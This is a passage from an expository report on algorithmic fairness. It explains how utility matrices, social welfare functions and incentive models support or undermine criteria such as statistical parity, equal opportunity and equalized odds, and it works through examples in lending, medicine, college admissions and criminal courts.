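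The first proof needs w01 = w00, which is a stronger condition than it may seem. Suppose D = 1 adds 1 to anyone's utility, and Y = 1 adds another 1 regardless of D. A group's average utility is then its share with D = 1 plus its base rate. A group whose base rate is 10 points lower would need a share with D = 1 that is 10 points higher to have the same average utility. Equal opportunity avoids this problem because it compares only people with the same outcome.

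Because the utilities cancel, their size and sign don't affect the criterion. Equal opportunity follows whether a loan is worth 3 or 3,000 to people who repay it, and even if loans harm them. The criterion comes from comparing only people with Y = 1. Comparing whole groups with general error costs gives the offsetting line instead, so equal utility implies equal error rates only if we don't average over people with different outcomes.

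The size of the utilities does matter once a small inequality is acceptable. Baumann and colleagues show that the utility gap among people with Y = 1 is the TPR gap multiplied by the difference between w11 and w01. If a regulator tolerates a utility gap of at most τ, the limit is

TPR gap ≤ τ / |w11 − w01|.

For a loan worth 3 to people who repay it and a tolerance of 0.15, the TPRs may differ by five percentage points. This limit becomes stricter as the stakes rise and does not depend on the groups' risks. The gap that Menghani and colleagues allow grows with the difference in risk and, if the penalty for a gap is fixed, with the losses from errors. The two derivations therefore lead to different conclusions about whether higher stakes justify larger gaps. In a tolerance on group utility, the losses from errors measure the harm of a disparity, while in the linear limit they measure the benefit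 of treating people according to their risk.

### What each criterion commits its user to believe

Anyone who derives a criterion in this way accepts that the relevant outcomes are equally good or bad in both groups, an assumption that a later section examines. They also accept that equality is worth having even if it makes everyone worse off. Their other commitments vary from one derivation to another.

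- Statistical parity: everyone has the same claim, and D = 1 is worth as much to people with Y = 0 as to people with Y = 1. In lending, this means that a loan is as good for someone who will default as for someone who will repay. In court, the assumption about utility is plausible, and the difficulty is the belief that future offenders have as strong a claim to release as harmless people.
- Equal opportunity: only people with Y = 1 have a claim. A lender who adopts it need not consider what happens to borrowers who default.
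- Equal FPR: only people with Y = 0 have a claim.
- Equalized odds: people with Y = 1 and people with Y = 0 both have claims, and a benefit to one set cannot make up for a loss to the other. The user doesn't have to decide which error is worse.
- Predictive parity: only people who receive D = 1 have a claim, and the outcome affects how good D = 1 is for them. Under this view, borrowers in each group should benefit equally from their loans on average, but it doesn't matter how many good applicants the lender refused.
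- Sufficiency: people who receive the same recommendation have the same claim, and this applies to D = 0 as well as D = 1.

Predictive parity and sufficiency are the hardest to defend on these terms, because they make a person's moral claim depend on the decision they have already received. A bank that refuses most good applicants from one group can still satisfy predictive parity. Insurance is an exception. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* argues for sufficiency in private insurance where customers share only bad luck and owe each other no compensation for differences in risk. People who pay the same premium have bought the same protection, so if one group's insurance claims are lower on average at that premium, the insurer has been overestimating that group's risk.

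Baumann and colleagues question each assumption behind equal opportunity for loans: a loan may harm people who can't repay it, defaulters' interests may matter, and equality may not be worth a loss to both men and women. The framework shows which assumption each objection rejects, though it doesn't settle who is right. Someone who objects to equal opportunity because default harms borrowers is rejecting the choice of whom to compare, and changing the value of a repaid loan would not answer the objection.

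Some criteria based on utility don't fit the framework. Baumann and colleagues give the example of envy-freeness, which requires each group to prefer its own treatment to what it would have received as the other group. This compares one group with itself under two rules. If a classifier ignores group membership and applies the same threshold to everyone, changing groups would not alter anyone's treatment, so neither group envies the other, however unequal their utilities are.

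### A cancer drug and statistical parity

Baumann and colleagues use a hospital's choice of patients for a new cancer drug to show what a wrong utility matrix can do. Let D = 1 mean treatment and Y = 1 mean that the patient would have no serious side effects. The unit of utility is the disability-adjusted life year, so −1 is the loss of a year in full health. Over the next year, the utilities are as follows:

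| | Y = 1 (no serious side effects) | Y = 0 (serious side effects) |
|---|---|---|
| D = 1 (treated) | 0 | −0.8 |
| D = 0 (not treated) | −0.4 | −0.4 |

A patient whom the drug suits gains 0.4 from treatment, and a patient who has serious side effects loses 0.4. (The 2023 text misprints the gain, and *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* corrects it.) Treatment therefore benefits a patient on average only if the chance of avoiding side effects is above 50%. The hospital uses the same threshold, because both the drug and the treatment of side effects are expensive. Minority patients are more likely to have side effects because the clinical trials did not represent them well, so the hospital treats a smaller share of them.

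One argument for statistical parity is that all the patients have cancer, and no one deserves treatment less for being prone to side effects. To see what parity implies, suppose each group has 100 patients. In the majority, 60 have an 80% chance of avoiding side effects and 40 have a 30% chance. In the minority, 30 have an 80% chance and 70 have a 30% chance. Treatment raises expected utility by 0.24 for a patient with an 80% chance and lowers it by 0.16 for a patient with a 30% chance.

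| Rule | Majority treated | Minority treated | Majority's average utility | Minority's average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone above 50% | 60 | 30 | −0.256 | −0.328 |
| Parity by treating more of the minority | 60 | 60 | −0.256 | −0.376 |
| Parity by changing both groups | 45 | 45 | −0.292 | −0.352 |
| Parity by treating fewer of the majority | 30 | 30 | −0.328 | −0.328 |

If the hospital reaches parity by treating more minority patients, it gives 30 of them a drug that will probably harm them. If it changes how many patients it treats in both groups, both are worse off. Statistical parity fails here because it assumes that treatment benefits everyone equally.

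Even with the corrected matrix, equal utility is a poor requirement. The last row has equal utility as well as equal treatment rates, but only because the hospital denies a useful drug to 30 majority patients. Under the first rule, each minority patient already gets the better of the two options, so changing who is treated cannot raise the minority's average utility. Baumann and colleagues therefore combine the corrected matrix with a rule that puts the worst-off group first, which allows the hospital to keep its threshold. The minority remains at a disadvantage, and the remedy is to include more minority patients in trials and develop drugs that suit them better.

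The conclusion also depends on the utility assigned to serious side effects. If a treated patient who had them had a utility of −0.5 instead of −0.8, treatment would benefit anyone with more than a 20% chance of avoiding them. With its 50% threshold, the hospital would then deny 70 minority patients and 40 majority patients a drug that would help them on average, and parity at 60 patients each would make the minority better off.

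### Small gaps in probability, large gaps in utility

A regulator who can't achieve exact equality may accept a classifier whose probabilities differ between groups by less than some small number ε. Fadina and Schmidt (2024), in *When fairness metrics fail*, whose paper they revised in 2026, examine what this guarantees about utility. They write the gap between two groups' average utilities as a sum of three products:

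utility gap = (w11 − w10) × ΔP(Y = 1, D = 1) + (w00 − w01) × ΔP(Y = 0, D = 0) + (w10 − w01) × ΔP(D = 1).

Here Δ is the first group's probability minus the second group's. If the three utility differences are each at most K in absolute value, and the probability differences are each at most ε in absolute value, then each product is at most εK in absolute value, and the utility gap is at most 3εK.

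Fadina and Schmidt also prove that if either of the first two probabilities differs at all between the groups, some utility matrix makes the gap arbitrarily large. They describe such a classifier as potentially "maximally unfair", which makes the result sound more alarming than it is. The result depends on allowing utilities of any size, but a real loan or degree has a limited value. The bound is more useful because a regulator can use it to calculate how small ε must be. For example, to keep the gap below 1,000 dollars when K is 100,000 dollars, ε can be no more than a third of a percentage point.

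Guaranteeing equal expected utility for every utility matrix requires all the joint probabilities of recommendation and outcome to be equal across groups, and therefore equal base rates. Fadina and Schmidt give several conditions that ensure equal utility, such as equalized odds together with equal base rates. For this condition they also require the two kinds of wrong recommendation to have equal utility, but the group-utility equation shows that this is unnecessary. Another of their conditions is sufficiency together with statistical parity, which also forces base rates to be equal because a group's base rate is determined by its share with D = 1, its PPV and its false omission rate. None of these conditions applies to groups whose base rates differ.

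Their college example shows how equal treatment can leave a large gap. A college admits 80% of applicants from each of two groups. Among the students it admits, 90% of the first group and 70% of the second complete their degrees. A completed degree is worth 170,000, and dropping out or being refused is worth 0. The average utilities are

- first group: 0.8 × 0.9 × 170,000 = 122,400
- second group: 0.8 × 0.7 × 170,000 = 95,200

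The difference is 27,200 per applicant, even though statistical parity holds exactly. The general bound is 3 × 0.16 × 170,000 = 81,600, three times the actual difference, because only one of the three products is nonzero here.

The college can't close this gap by admitting more people from the second group. Even if it admits all of them, their average is 0.7 × 170,000 = 119,000, which leaves a gap of 3,400. If dropping out also means a debt of 60,000, the gap under equal admission grows to 36,800, and admitting everyone in the second group still leaves a gap of 16,600. Fadina and Schmidt conclude that the college has to raise completion rates in the second group.

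They also consider a college with 1,000 places and 1,250 applicants, 250 of them from the second group. Without the debt, utilities are equal if the college admits about 97% of the second group, which leaves places for about 76% of the first. The number of graduates would fall from 860 to about 851. All these figures assume that the additional students would complete their degrees at the same 70% rate as those the college already admits. If the college currently picks the applicants most likely to finish, the additional students would graduate at a lower rate, and equalizing utilities would reduce the number of graduates further or be impossible.

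More approvals do close the gap in another of their examples, on mortgages. Over ten years, a mortgage that the borrower repays is worth 310,000 to the borrower, a default leaves 160,000, and an applicant whom the bank refuses ends up with 190,000. The bank approves 80% of each group, and 95% of approved borrowers in the first group repay, compared with 90% in the second. An approval is then worth an average of 112,500 more than a refusal in the first group and 105,000 more in the second. If the bank approves a share p of the second group, the utility gap is

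0.8 × 112,500 − p × 105,000 = 90,000 − 105,000p.

At p = 0.8 the gap is 6,000, and it disappears at p = 0.857. To make the groups equal, the bank should therefore approve more applicants from the second group, even though they default twice as often. Fadina and Schmidt reach the opposite conclusion because their calculation keeps the number of successful borrowers fixed when the approval rate changes. With these values, a mortgage benefits anyone whose chance of repaying is above 20%, so the extra approvals would help applicants even if they repaid much less often than current borrowers. The bank may need a far higher chance of repayment to break even.

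## Parity derived from social welfare and from people's incentives

Requiring equal group utility assumes that groups should do equally well. Parity would be better justified if it followed from a goal defined without reference to groups. Researchers have tried two such goals. One is high social welfare, where gains to badly off people count for more. The other is a low crime rate, in a model where people decide whether to offend based partly on how often the court convicts the guilty and the innocent.

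### Alpha fairness

A social welfare function combines everyone's utilities into one number, so that society can rank different distributions. The alpha-fairness function has a single setting, α, which is zero or more:

W = Σ u_i^(1 − α) / (1 − α), or W = Σ log(u_i) when α = 1.

Here u_i is the utility of person i, which must be positive. A small gain to that person counts in proportion to u_i^(−α). At α = 0 all gains count equally, and W is total utility. At α = 1 a gain counts half as much if it goes to someone with twice the utility, and at α = 2 it counts a quarter as much. As α grows without limit, only the worst-off person matters, a rule economists associate with the philosopher John Rawls. The case α = 1, known as proportional fairness, corresponds to John Nash's 1950 solution for bargaining problems.

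Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, asked whether maximizing this function produces any of the usual kinds of parity. In their model, an institution has a fixed number of loans, interviews or places to give out, and D = 1 means getting one. Person i has utility b_i if refused and a_i + b_i if selected. Selecting them therefore raises welfare by

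((a_i + b_i)^(1 − α) − b_i^(1 − α)) / (1 − α), or log(a_i + b_i) − log(b_i) when α = 1.

This amount doesn't depend on who else gets a place, so the best policy is to select the people with the largest amounts until the places run out. Suppose one applicant has a baseline of 2 and would gain 1, and another has a baseline of 1 and would gain 0.6. Their groups don't affect the choice between them. At α = 0 the first applicant gets the place. At α = 1 the second does, because log(1.6/1) is 0.47 and log(3/2) is only 0.41.

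Parity between groups then depends on how baselines and benefits are distributed. In the first of Chen and colleagues' three scenarios, the benefit of selection ranges evenly from 1.5 down to 0.5 in the majority and from 1 down to 0.2 in a protected group with a lower baseline, which makes up a third of the population. The institution selects 60% of everyone. The qualified people (Y = 1) are the 65% of the majority and the 50% of the protected group who would benefit most. With baselines of 1 for the majority and 0.5 for the protected group, the best selection is as follows:

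| α | Selected: majority, protected | TPR: majority, protected | PPV: majority, protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75%, 31% | 100%, 62% | 87%, 100% |
| 0.59 | 65%, 50% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| 0.84 | 60%, 60% | 92%, 100% | 100%, 83% |
| 1 | 57%, 67% | 87%, 100% | 100%, 75% |
| 2 | 40%, 100% | 62%, 100% | 100%, 50% |

At the optimum, the last person selected in each group adds the same amount to welfare, unless everyone in one group has already been selected. When the institution selects 60% of both groups, the last person selected gains 0.9 in the majority and 0.52 in the protected group. Maximizing total utility would therefore give more places to the majority, while maximizing proportional fairness would give more to the protected group. Chen and colleagues found that statistical parity is optimal in this scenario only at an intermediate α of 0.833, and that parity usually requires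 an α below 1. Someone who accepts proportional fairness should therefore usually want the protected group to have the higher selection rate.

In some cases no α gives parity. In the second scenario, some protected applicants would gain more than anyone else, such as talented students from poor families applying to university. If there are places for a quarter of the population, even maximizing total utility means selecting 33% of the protected group and 21% of the majority, and a higher α widens the difference. In the third scenario, selection would harm a third of the protected group, for example by giving them mortgages that end in eviction. Selecting 80% of each group would then mean deliberately harming some protected applicants, which never maximizes the function.

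Chen and colleagues' condition for "equalized odds" covers only people with Y = 1, so this report calls it equal opportunity. If there are exactly as many places as qualified people, the TPRs are equal only when the institution selects all the qualified people and nobody else, as in the second row of the table. Chen and colleagues conclude that equal opportunity then requires nothing beyond accuracy. With fewer places, equal opportunity generally corresponds to a lower α than statistical parity does.

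They found predictive parity even less useful. When places are scarce, nearly everyone selected is qualified, so predictive parity holds at almost any α. It becomes informative only if the institution selects more people than are qualified, which few institutions want to do. They suggest parole may be an exception.

The last two findings depend on the strong assumption that the institution can select people within each group exactly in order of qualification. The court in the earlier example can't do this, because some defendants at 20% risk reoffend and some at 70% do not. When outcomes are uncertain, equal TPRs and maximum accuracy are different goals even if the number of places matches the number of qualified people.

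The value of α is also hard to interpret, because it depends on where the utility scale starts. Adding a constant to every utility does not affect decisions based on expected total utility, but it changes the α that parity requires. If everyone in the table had 10 more units of utility, that α would be about 9 instead of 0.84. Chen and colleagues allow such a shift to make all utilities positive. Someone who uses α = 1 as a benchmark must therefore first decide what zero utility means.

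### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

One argument for giving extra weight to the badly off rests on self-interest under uncertainty. Rawls proposed judging social arrangements from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which position in society one will occupy. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Ferrari and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to classifiers. The chooser is averse to risk and has an equal chance of being any of the people the classifier judges. A benefit b has utility b^r to the chooser, with r between 0 and 1. The chooser prefers the classifier with the highest average of b^r, which also has the highest alpha-fairness welfare at α = 1 − r.

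Their example has four models, each of which gives benefits to five people. The last column uses r = 0.5.

| Model | Benefits | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 for everyone | 0.894 |
| B | 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2 | 0.884 |
| C | 1 for everyone | 1.000 |
| D | 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1, 1.3 | 0.996 |

A and B have the same total, and the chooser prefers the equal distribution. But the chooser also prefers D to A, although D is unequal, because four people gain a good deal and the fifth loses only 0.02. A pure measure of inequality would favor A. (So would a concern only for the worst-off person, but α has to exceed about 64 before the function agrees.)

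Heidari and colleagues also argue from axioms. Suppose that a welfare function is continuous, rises when everyone gains, and doesn't depend on people's identities. Suppose also that its ranking of two distributions doesn't depend on people who get the same benefit in both, and doesn't change when every benefit is multiplied by the same number. Then the function must belong to the alpha-fairness family. The scaling axiom excludes many other ways of favoring the badly off, and it makes sense only if zero benefit has a definite meaning.

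In the test on the COMPAS data, D = 1 is the favorable label. A person's benefit is 0 if they deserve that label but don't get it, 1 if their label is correct, and 1.5 if they get the favorable label without deserving it. Everyone is better off with D = 1, so welfare is highest when everyone gets it. This satisfies equalized odds, with an FPR of 100% and an FNR of 0% in every group, but only because the classifier no longer distinguishes between people.

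Heidari and colleagues therefore minimize prediction error subject to a minimum level of welfare. As they raised the minimum, the gaps in FPR and FNR between racial groups shrank. Part of this is mechanical, because the classifier moves towards giving everyone the same label. The result also depends on assuming that the person behind the veil of ignorance could turn out to be any defendant but not a victim of crime, so the only drawback of leniency is lower accuracy.

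### Stricter constraints that benefit no group

If maximizing welfare doesn't generally lead to parity, imposing parity may reduce welfare. Hu and Chen (2019) show in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* that a stricter fairness constraint can make every group worse off. They measure a group's welfare by the share of its members who get the favorable label, D = 1. Their classifier is a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between two classes and penalizes points on the wrong side or too close to it. The fairness constraint limits the covariance between group membership and position relative to the boundary to ε, so a smaller ε is stricter.

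Their construction starts from a constraint that already affects the classifier, and reduces ε.

1. At first the boundary moves without crossing anyone. All the labels stay the same, so neither group gains, but the classifier's own objective gets worse.
2. At certain values of ε, which Hu and Chen call breakpoints, someone's position changes. If that person loses the favorable label, their group is worse off, the other group is no better off, and the classifier's objective is worse again.
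3. If people in both groups lose the label over several breakpoints, both groups are worse off than under the looser constraint.

A decision-maker who always prefers a stricter parity constraint (a smaller ε) violates the Pareto principle, which forbids choosing an option when everyone prefers another. Hu and Chen show this with census records used to predict income. As they tightened the constraint, welfare for women and men rose and fell, and some stricter settings were Pareto-dominated by looser ones.

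They count a person as misclassified as soon as the penalty on that person reaches its maximum, but a support vector machine also applies this penalty to correctly classified people who are too close to the boundary. Their exact breakpoints are therefore unreliable, but the main conclusion still holds, as a simpler example shows. Suppose a lender must use the same cut-off for everyone and keep the TPR gap within five points.

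| Cut-off for repayment | TPR, group A | TPR, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| 50% | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| 70% | 50% | 45% | 5 points |

Without the constraint, the lender uses a cut-off of 50%. It can comply by moving the cut-off either way, and if defaults are expensive it will raise it to 70%, denying loans to good applicants in both groups who would otherwise have received them. A limit on the gap doesn't require the rates to move in a particular direction.

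How bad this is depends on how welfare is measured. Hu and Chen count every favorable label as a benefit, including a loan to someone who will default. If default harms borrowers, a stricter constraint that removes such loans may make a group better off. This objection doesn't apply to the example above, which counts only people who would repay.

Hu and Chen also try to work backwards from a classifier's decisions to the weights that society would have to place on each person for those decisions to maximize welfare. Their weights are inversely proportional to what each person gains from D = 1, so everyone's weighted gain is the same. For yes-or-no decisions this proves very little, because giving the favorable labels to any other set of people of the same size would produce the same welfare.

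### A planner who judges groups

The regulator, or planner, in *First-See-Then-Design* looks only at the average utility of each group. An egalitarian planner wants the differences between groups to be small. A Rawlsian planner wants the worst-off group to have as much utility as possible. Suppose one policy gives two groups utilities of 4 and 3, and another gives both groups 2. The Rawlsian prefers the first policy because its worst-off group gets 3 instead of 2. The egalitarian, who alone assumes that equality is valuable in itself, prefers the second.

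The paper calculates the decision-maker's utility and the planner's utility for many policies, discards any policy that another beats on one measure and at least matches on the other, and lets the people involved choose from the rest instead of setting a limit in advance. For the German credit data, with women and men as the groups, it gives applicants a utility of 10 for a repaid loan, −5 for a default, −1 for a refusal if they would have repaid, and 0 for a refusal if they would not have. With separate rules for women and men, the Rawlsian optimum left the lender with about 98% of its maximum utility. Eliminating the difference between the groups left it with less than 75%.

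The paper also considers lotteries, in which the chance of a loan rises smoothly with the applicant's chance of repaying. Suppose one policy leaves women 2 units better off than men and another leaves men 2 units better off than women. Tossing a coin to choose between them makes the groups equal in expected utility and gives the lender the average of its utilities under the two policies. On the German test data, the paper measures the share of the area between a poor outcome and the ideal one that the available policies cover. With separate rules for women and men, lotteries raised this share from 0.63 to 0.96 for the egalitarian planner but made almost no difference for the Rawlsian one (0.98 without lotteries and 0.97 with them). These figures are averages over the lottery's possible results, and an applicant who loses a loan in the lottery may still object.

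### How incentives lead to equal error rates

All the models so far take people's outcomes as given. *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (Jung, Kannan and colleagues, 2020) lets people choose them. (Christopher Jung, the first author, is not the Jung who proposed risk-adjusted regression.) In this model, Y = 1 means that a person committed a crime and D = 1 means that the court finds them guilty. The court decides after people have chosen whether to commit a crime, but it sees only imperfect evidence of what they chose. The court aims only to minimize the number of crimes.

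1. A person who commits a crime gains ρ and, if found guilty, pays a penalty κ. A person who does not commit one has an outside option worth ω, such as a legal job, but may still be found guilty by mistake. The expected utilities are ρ − κ × TPR for crime and ω − κ × FPR for staying innocent.
2. The person therefore commits the crime if

TPR − FPR ≤ (ρ − ω)/κ.

The left side is the disincentive, the amount by which committing a crime raises the chance of punishment. The right side is the person's temptation. A higher FPR weakens the disincentive because people who commit no crime are then more likely to be punished anyway.

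3. A group's crime rate is the share of its members whose temptation is at least as large as the disincentive. Temptations can differ between groups, because legal jobs may be scarcer in one of them. But in every group a larger disincentive can only lower the crime rate or leave it unchanged.
4. Each piece of evidence on which the court convicts adds its frequency among guilty people to the TPR and its frequency among innocent people to the FPR. The disincentive is therefore largest if the court convicts on exactly the evidence that is more common among the guilty.
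5. If the guilty produce the same evidence in every group, and so do the innocent, this rule is the same for everyone. It gives all groups the same TPR and the same FPR.

The temptations drop out in the fourth step, so the court doesn't need to know how they differ between groups. Crime rates will usually still differ between groups, and when they do, predictive parity fails.

### A court with four levels of evidence

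Suppose the evidence has four levels:

| Evidence | Innocent people | Guilty people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5% |
| Weak | 30% | 15% |
| Moderate | 15% | 30% |
| Strong | 5% | 50% |

Convicting on moderate or strong evidence deters crime best. It gives a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20%, so the disincentive (TPR − FPR) is 0.6. The disincentive is only 0.45 if conviction requires strong evidence (50% − 5%) or if weak evidence is also enough (95% − 50%).

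Two groups have 100 people each. Temptation to commit crime is spread evenly from 0 to 1 in group A and from −0.25 to 0.75 in group B, whose members have better jobs. With a disincentive of 0.6, 40 people in group A and 15 in group B commit crimes.

A court could instead follow the single-threshold rule, which is optimal when risks are fixed, and convict whenever guilt is at least 50% likely. Moderate evidence doubles the odds of guilt. In group A it raises them from 40:60 to 80:60, a probability of 57%, so the court convicts. In group B it raises them from 15:85 to 30:85, or 26%, so the court convicts only on strong evidence. But this leaves members of group B with a disincentive of only 0.45, so 30 of them commit crimes. The probability of guilt on moderate evidence then rises to 46%, which is still too low to convict.

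| Rule | Crimes: A, B | FPR: A, B | FNR: A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convict on moderate or strong evidence | 40, 15 | 20%, 20% | 20%, 20% |
| Convict if guilt is at least 50% likely | 40, 30 | 20%, 5% | 20%, 50% |

The second rule treats group B's low crime rate as evidence of innocence. This is statistically sound, but it gives each member of the group a benefit they keep even if they offend. Jung and colleagues conclude that the court should commit in advance to ignoring group membership. The commitment matters because, once the crimes have happened, the court would make fewer mistakes by using group membership.

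### What breaks the result

Equal error rates have a serious cost in this example. Under the first rule, the court convicts 12 guilty and 17 innocent people in group B, so most of its convictions there are wrong. The model counts this only as a loss of deterrence. If each wrongful conviction were as bad as 1.4 crimes, the total losses would be these:

| Convict on | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
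| Moderate or strong evidence | 40 + 1.4 × 12 = 56.8 | 15 + 1.4 × 17 = 38.8 |
| Strong evidence only | 55 + 1.4 × 2.25 = 58.2 | 30 + 1.4 × 3.5 = 34.9 |

If the court has to choose between these two rules, it should now convict group A on moderate evidence but require strong evidence for group B. The FPRs are then 20% for group A and 5% for group B, even though people still respond to incentives and the evidence is equally good in both groups. The derivation therefore holds only if the court cares about crime alone. If the court also treats false positives as harmful in themselves, the best rule again depends on how many people in each group are innocent.

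The result also fails when the quality of evidence differs between groups, as Jung and colleagues point out. Suppose the evidence is noisier in group B, where the four levels contain 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of innocent people and 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of guilty people. The best rule still convicts on moderate or strong evidence, but group B now has an FPR and an FNR of 30% each. Its disincentive falls to 0.4 and its crimes rise to 35. Setting both groups' FPRs to a common value between 20% and 30%, by convicting at random on one level of evidence, adds five crimes in total. Equalizing the disincentives by lowering group A's to 0.4 adds 20. Jung and colleagues likewise prove that, for a broad class of evidence distributions, including normal ones, equal FPRs or equal FNRs cause less crime than equal disincentives but more than the unconstrained optimum.

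If police inspect only some people, the disincentive to commit crime is multiplied by the inspection rate, but the court's best rule for judging the evidence stays the same, even when inspection rates differ between groups. Error rates are then equal among the people inspected but not in the whole population. If police inspect 50% of one group and 20% of another, a false positive rate of 20% means that 10% of innocent people in the first group and 4% in the second are found guilty. Jung and colleagues assume that officers seek successful inspections and therefore concentrate on the group with more crime until the crime rates are equal. This allocation can produce either the least or the most crime possible under the court's rule, depending on how temptations are distributed.

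Because people in this model choose whether to commit crimes, equal crime rates are another possible fairness constraint. In the original example, group A's rate is already as low as the court can make it, so the court could equalize the rates only by weakening deterrence in group B until its crimes rose from 15 to 40. Equal crime rates are optimal only if the best rule for each group happens to produce the same rate.

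Jung and colleagues propose using their result as a test. If people respond rationally but error rates differ between groups, either the rule doesn't minimize crime or the authorities observe one group more often or more accurately than another. An auditor needs only the error rates and doesn't have to find the marginal case, which avoids the problem of infra-marginality. However, a gap could also mean that the court cares about wrongful convictions, as in the calculation above.

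The result applies less well to COMPAS than to a verdict. A risk tool predicts a future offence partly from characteristics such as age, which a defendant can't change by obeying the law. Jung and colleagues assume that a person's group affects the evidence only through their choice, but acknowledge that this is unlikely to hold exactly. Tax audits and tests for cheating fit the model better, because most of the evidence comes from the act itself.

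### Comparing the two routes

Deriving parity from social welfare requires fewer assumptions about behavior than deriving it from incentives, but more about values. It requires comparable utilities with a meaningful zero and an agreed α. Even then, parity is optimal only by coincidence, because changing the number of places or the benefits changes the α at which parity is optimal. The more dependable result is that someone who wants the badly off to do better has no general reason to want equal rates, and may want the disadvantaged group to have the higher selection rate.

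Deriving parity from people's incentives gives exactly equal error rates for any distribution of temptations, without comparing one person's utility with another's. It assumes that people know and respond to the error rates, that the evidence is equally informative across groups, and that society wants only to reduce crime. Under these assumptions, the result contradicts the linear limit of Menghani and colleagues, which allows a group with higher risk to have a higher FPR. A difference in crime rates doesn't justify any gap, because any departure from the best rule weakens deterrence in at least one group.

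The two routes can also be combined. Someone behind a veil of ignorance might turn out to be a crime victim or an innocent suspect, so they would care about both crime and wrongful punishment. If they weighed the two as in the 1.4 calculation, they would choose a higher FPR for the group with more crime, even though they favored neither group.

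## The best decision rule under an error-rate constraint

A limit on the FPR gap still leaves many classifiers to choose from. A decision-maker who accepts the limit, for whatever reason, will want the permitted classifier with the highest total utility, which usually has a separate threshold for each group.

### A surcharge in one group and a discount in the other

The total gain is Σ D_i × (p_i × c_FN − (1 − p_i) × c_FP). With no limit on error rates, one threshold for everyone maximizes it. Suppose group A has the higher FPR under that threshold, and the limit is FPR(A) − FPR(B) ≤ t. In the linear limit of Menghani and colleagues, t is λ times the difference in average risk between the groups. Recommendations don't affect that difference, so t is fixed. Let n_A and n_B be the numbers of people with Y = 0 in the two groups.

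1. Giving D = 1 to a member of group A with risk p adds (1 − p)/n_A to the group's expected FPR. In group B, it adds (1 − p)/n_B.
2. Put a price μ on the gap and maximize total gain − μ × (FPR(A) − FPR(B) − t). Mathematicians call μ a Lagrange multiplier.
3. Collect the terms for each person. The gain from D = 1 is now

group A: p × c_FN − (1 − p) × (c_FP + μ/n_A)

group B: p × c_FN − (1 − p) × (c_FP − μ/n_B)

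4. These are the original gains with a new cost for a false positive. Group A pays a surcharge of μ/n_A and group B gets a discount of μ/n_B. Each group's threshold is its new false positive cost divided by the sum of that cost and c_FN.
5. Raise μ from zero until the gap falls to t. If the single threshold already meets the limit, μ stays at zero.

No other rule within the limit can achieve a higher gain. Any such rule has a gap of at most t, so the penalty never reduces its total. If its gain were higher than that of the thresholds, its total in step 2 would also be higher, which is impossible because the thresholds maximize that total.

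When both error costs are 1, each group's threshold is 0.50. Adding 0.25 to the cost of a false positive in group A raises its threshold to 1.25/2.25, or about 0.56. Subtracting 0.25 from that cost in group B lowers its threshold to 0.75/1.75, or about 0.43. The two adjustments are equal in size only if the groups contain equally many people with Y = 0. If group B had four times as many as group A, its adjustment would be 0.06 and its threshold would fall only to 0.48, so the threshold moves further in the group with fewer such people.

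The multiplier μ also measures how quickly utility falls as the limit tightens. If each group has 1,000 people with Y = 0 and the surcharge is 0.25, then μ is 250, so tightening the limit by one percentage point loses about 2.5 units of utility, equivalent to 2.5 extra errors.

Instead of a fixed limit, a decision-maker could face a penalty of c_Δ for each excess false positive. The thresholds take the same form, and in groups of equal size the surcharge and the discount are each half of c_Δ. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, prove a similar result for penalties on gaps in selection rates or TPRs. As the penalty grows, the best thresholds move from those that maximize utility to those that make the rates equal.

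### The cheapest way to close a gap

The court in the running example has defendants at only two levels of risk, 70% and 20%, so small values of μ change nothing. As μ rises, the labels of group B's low-risk members change first, because group B's threshold drops to 20% when μ reaches 45, while group A's doesn't rise to 70% until μ is about 67. Equalizing the FPRs with the least loss of expected utility therefore means labeling 12 more members of group B high risk, although about 10 of them would not reoffend.

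| Requirement | Cheapest change | Utility lost | FPR: A, B | TPR: A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | 36%, 20% | 84%, 70% |
| Equal FPR | Label 12 more people at 20% risk in group B | 7.2 | 36%, 36% | 84%, 76% |
| Equal TPR | Label 10 fewer people at 70% risk in group A | 4.0 | 30%, 20% | 70%, 70% |
| Equalized odds | Label about 7 fewer in group A and 9 more in group B | 8.1 | 32%, 32% | 74%, 74% |

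Equalizing the FPRs by releasing people from group A, as in the earlier lottery, would lose 10.7 in utility, so a court that maximizes utility would choose the solution that loses less. That solution benefits nobody in group A and leaves the harmless people in group B worse off. A looser limit works the same way. At λ = 1, the permitted gap is 8 points, and the court would label six more members of group B.

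Anyone who wants the limit in order to protect harmless people in group A should therefore add a second condition, that group B's FPR must not rise. The court then has to release people in group A, so the constraint helps the people it is meant to help, but utility falls by a further 3.5 units.

### Which pairs of error rates a group can reach

A group's FPR and TPR can be plotted as a point in a square, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical axis. At a threshold of 100%, nobody receives D = 1 and the point is in the lower left corner. Lowering the threshold moves the point up and to the right along the group's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, until everyone receives D = 1 and the point is in the upper right corner. A lottery between two thresholds can reach any point on the straight line between their points on the curve, and a lottery that ignores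 risk gives points on the diagonal. With thresholds and lotteries, a group can reach every point between the diagonal and its ROC curve.

Equal FPRs require the two groups to be on the same vertical line, and equal TPRs require the same horizontal line. If risks are spread continuously, setting a separate threshold for each group can satisfy either constraint. Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point. Thresholds alone can achieve this only where the two curves meet, which may be only at the corners, where the recommendations are useless. In that case, the group with the higher curve has to be moved below it by randomizing some of the group's recommendations.

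Hardt and colleagues showed in 2016 that each group needs at most one lottery between two thresholds. Everyone above the upper threshold receives D = 1, everyone below the lower one receives D = 0, and a lottery determines D for everyone in between. In the court example, the curves cross at an FPR of 32% and a TPR of 74%, but the court still needs lotteries because a threshold can't separate people with the same estimated risk.

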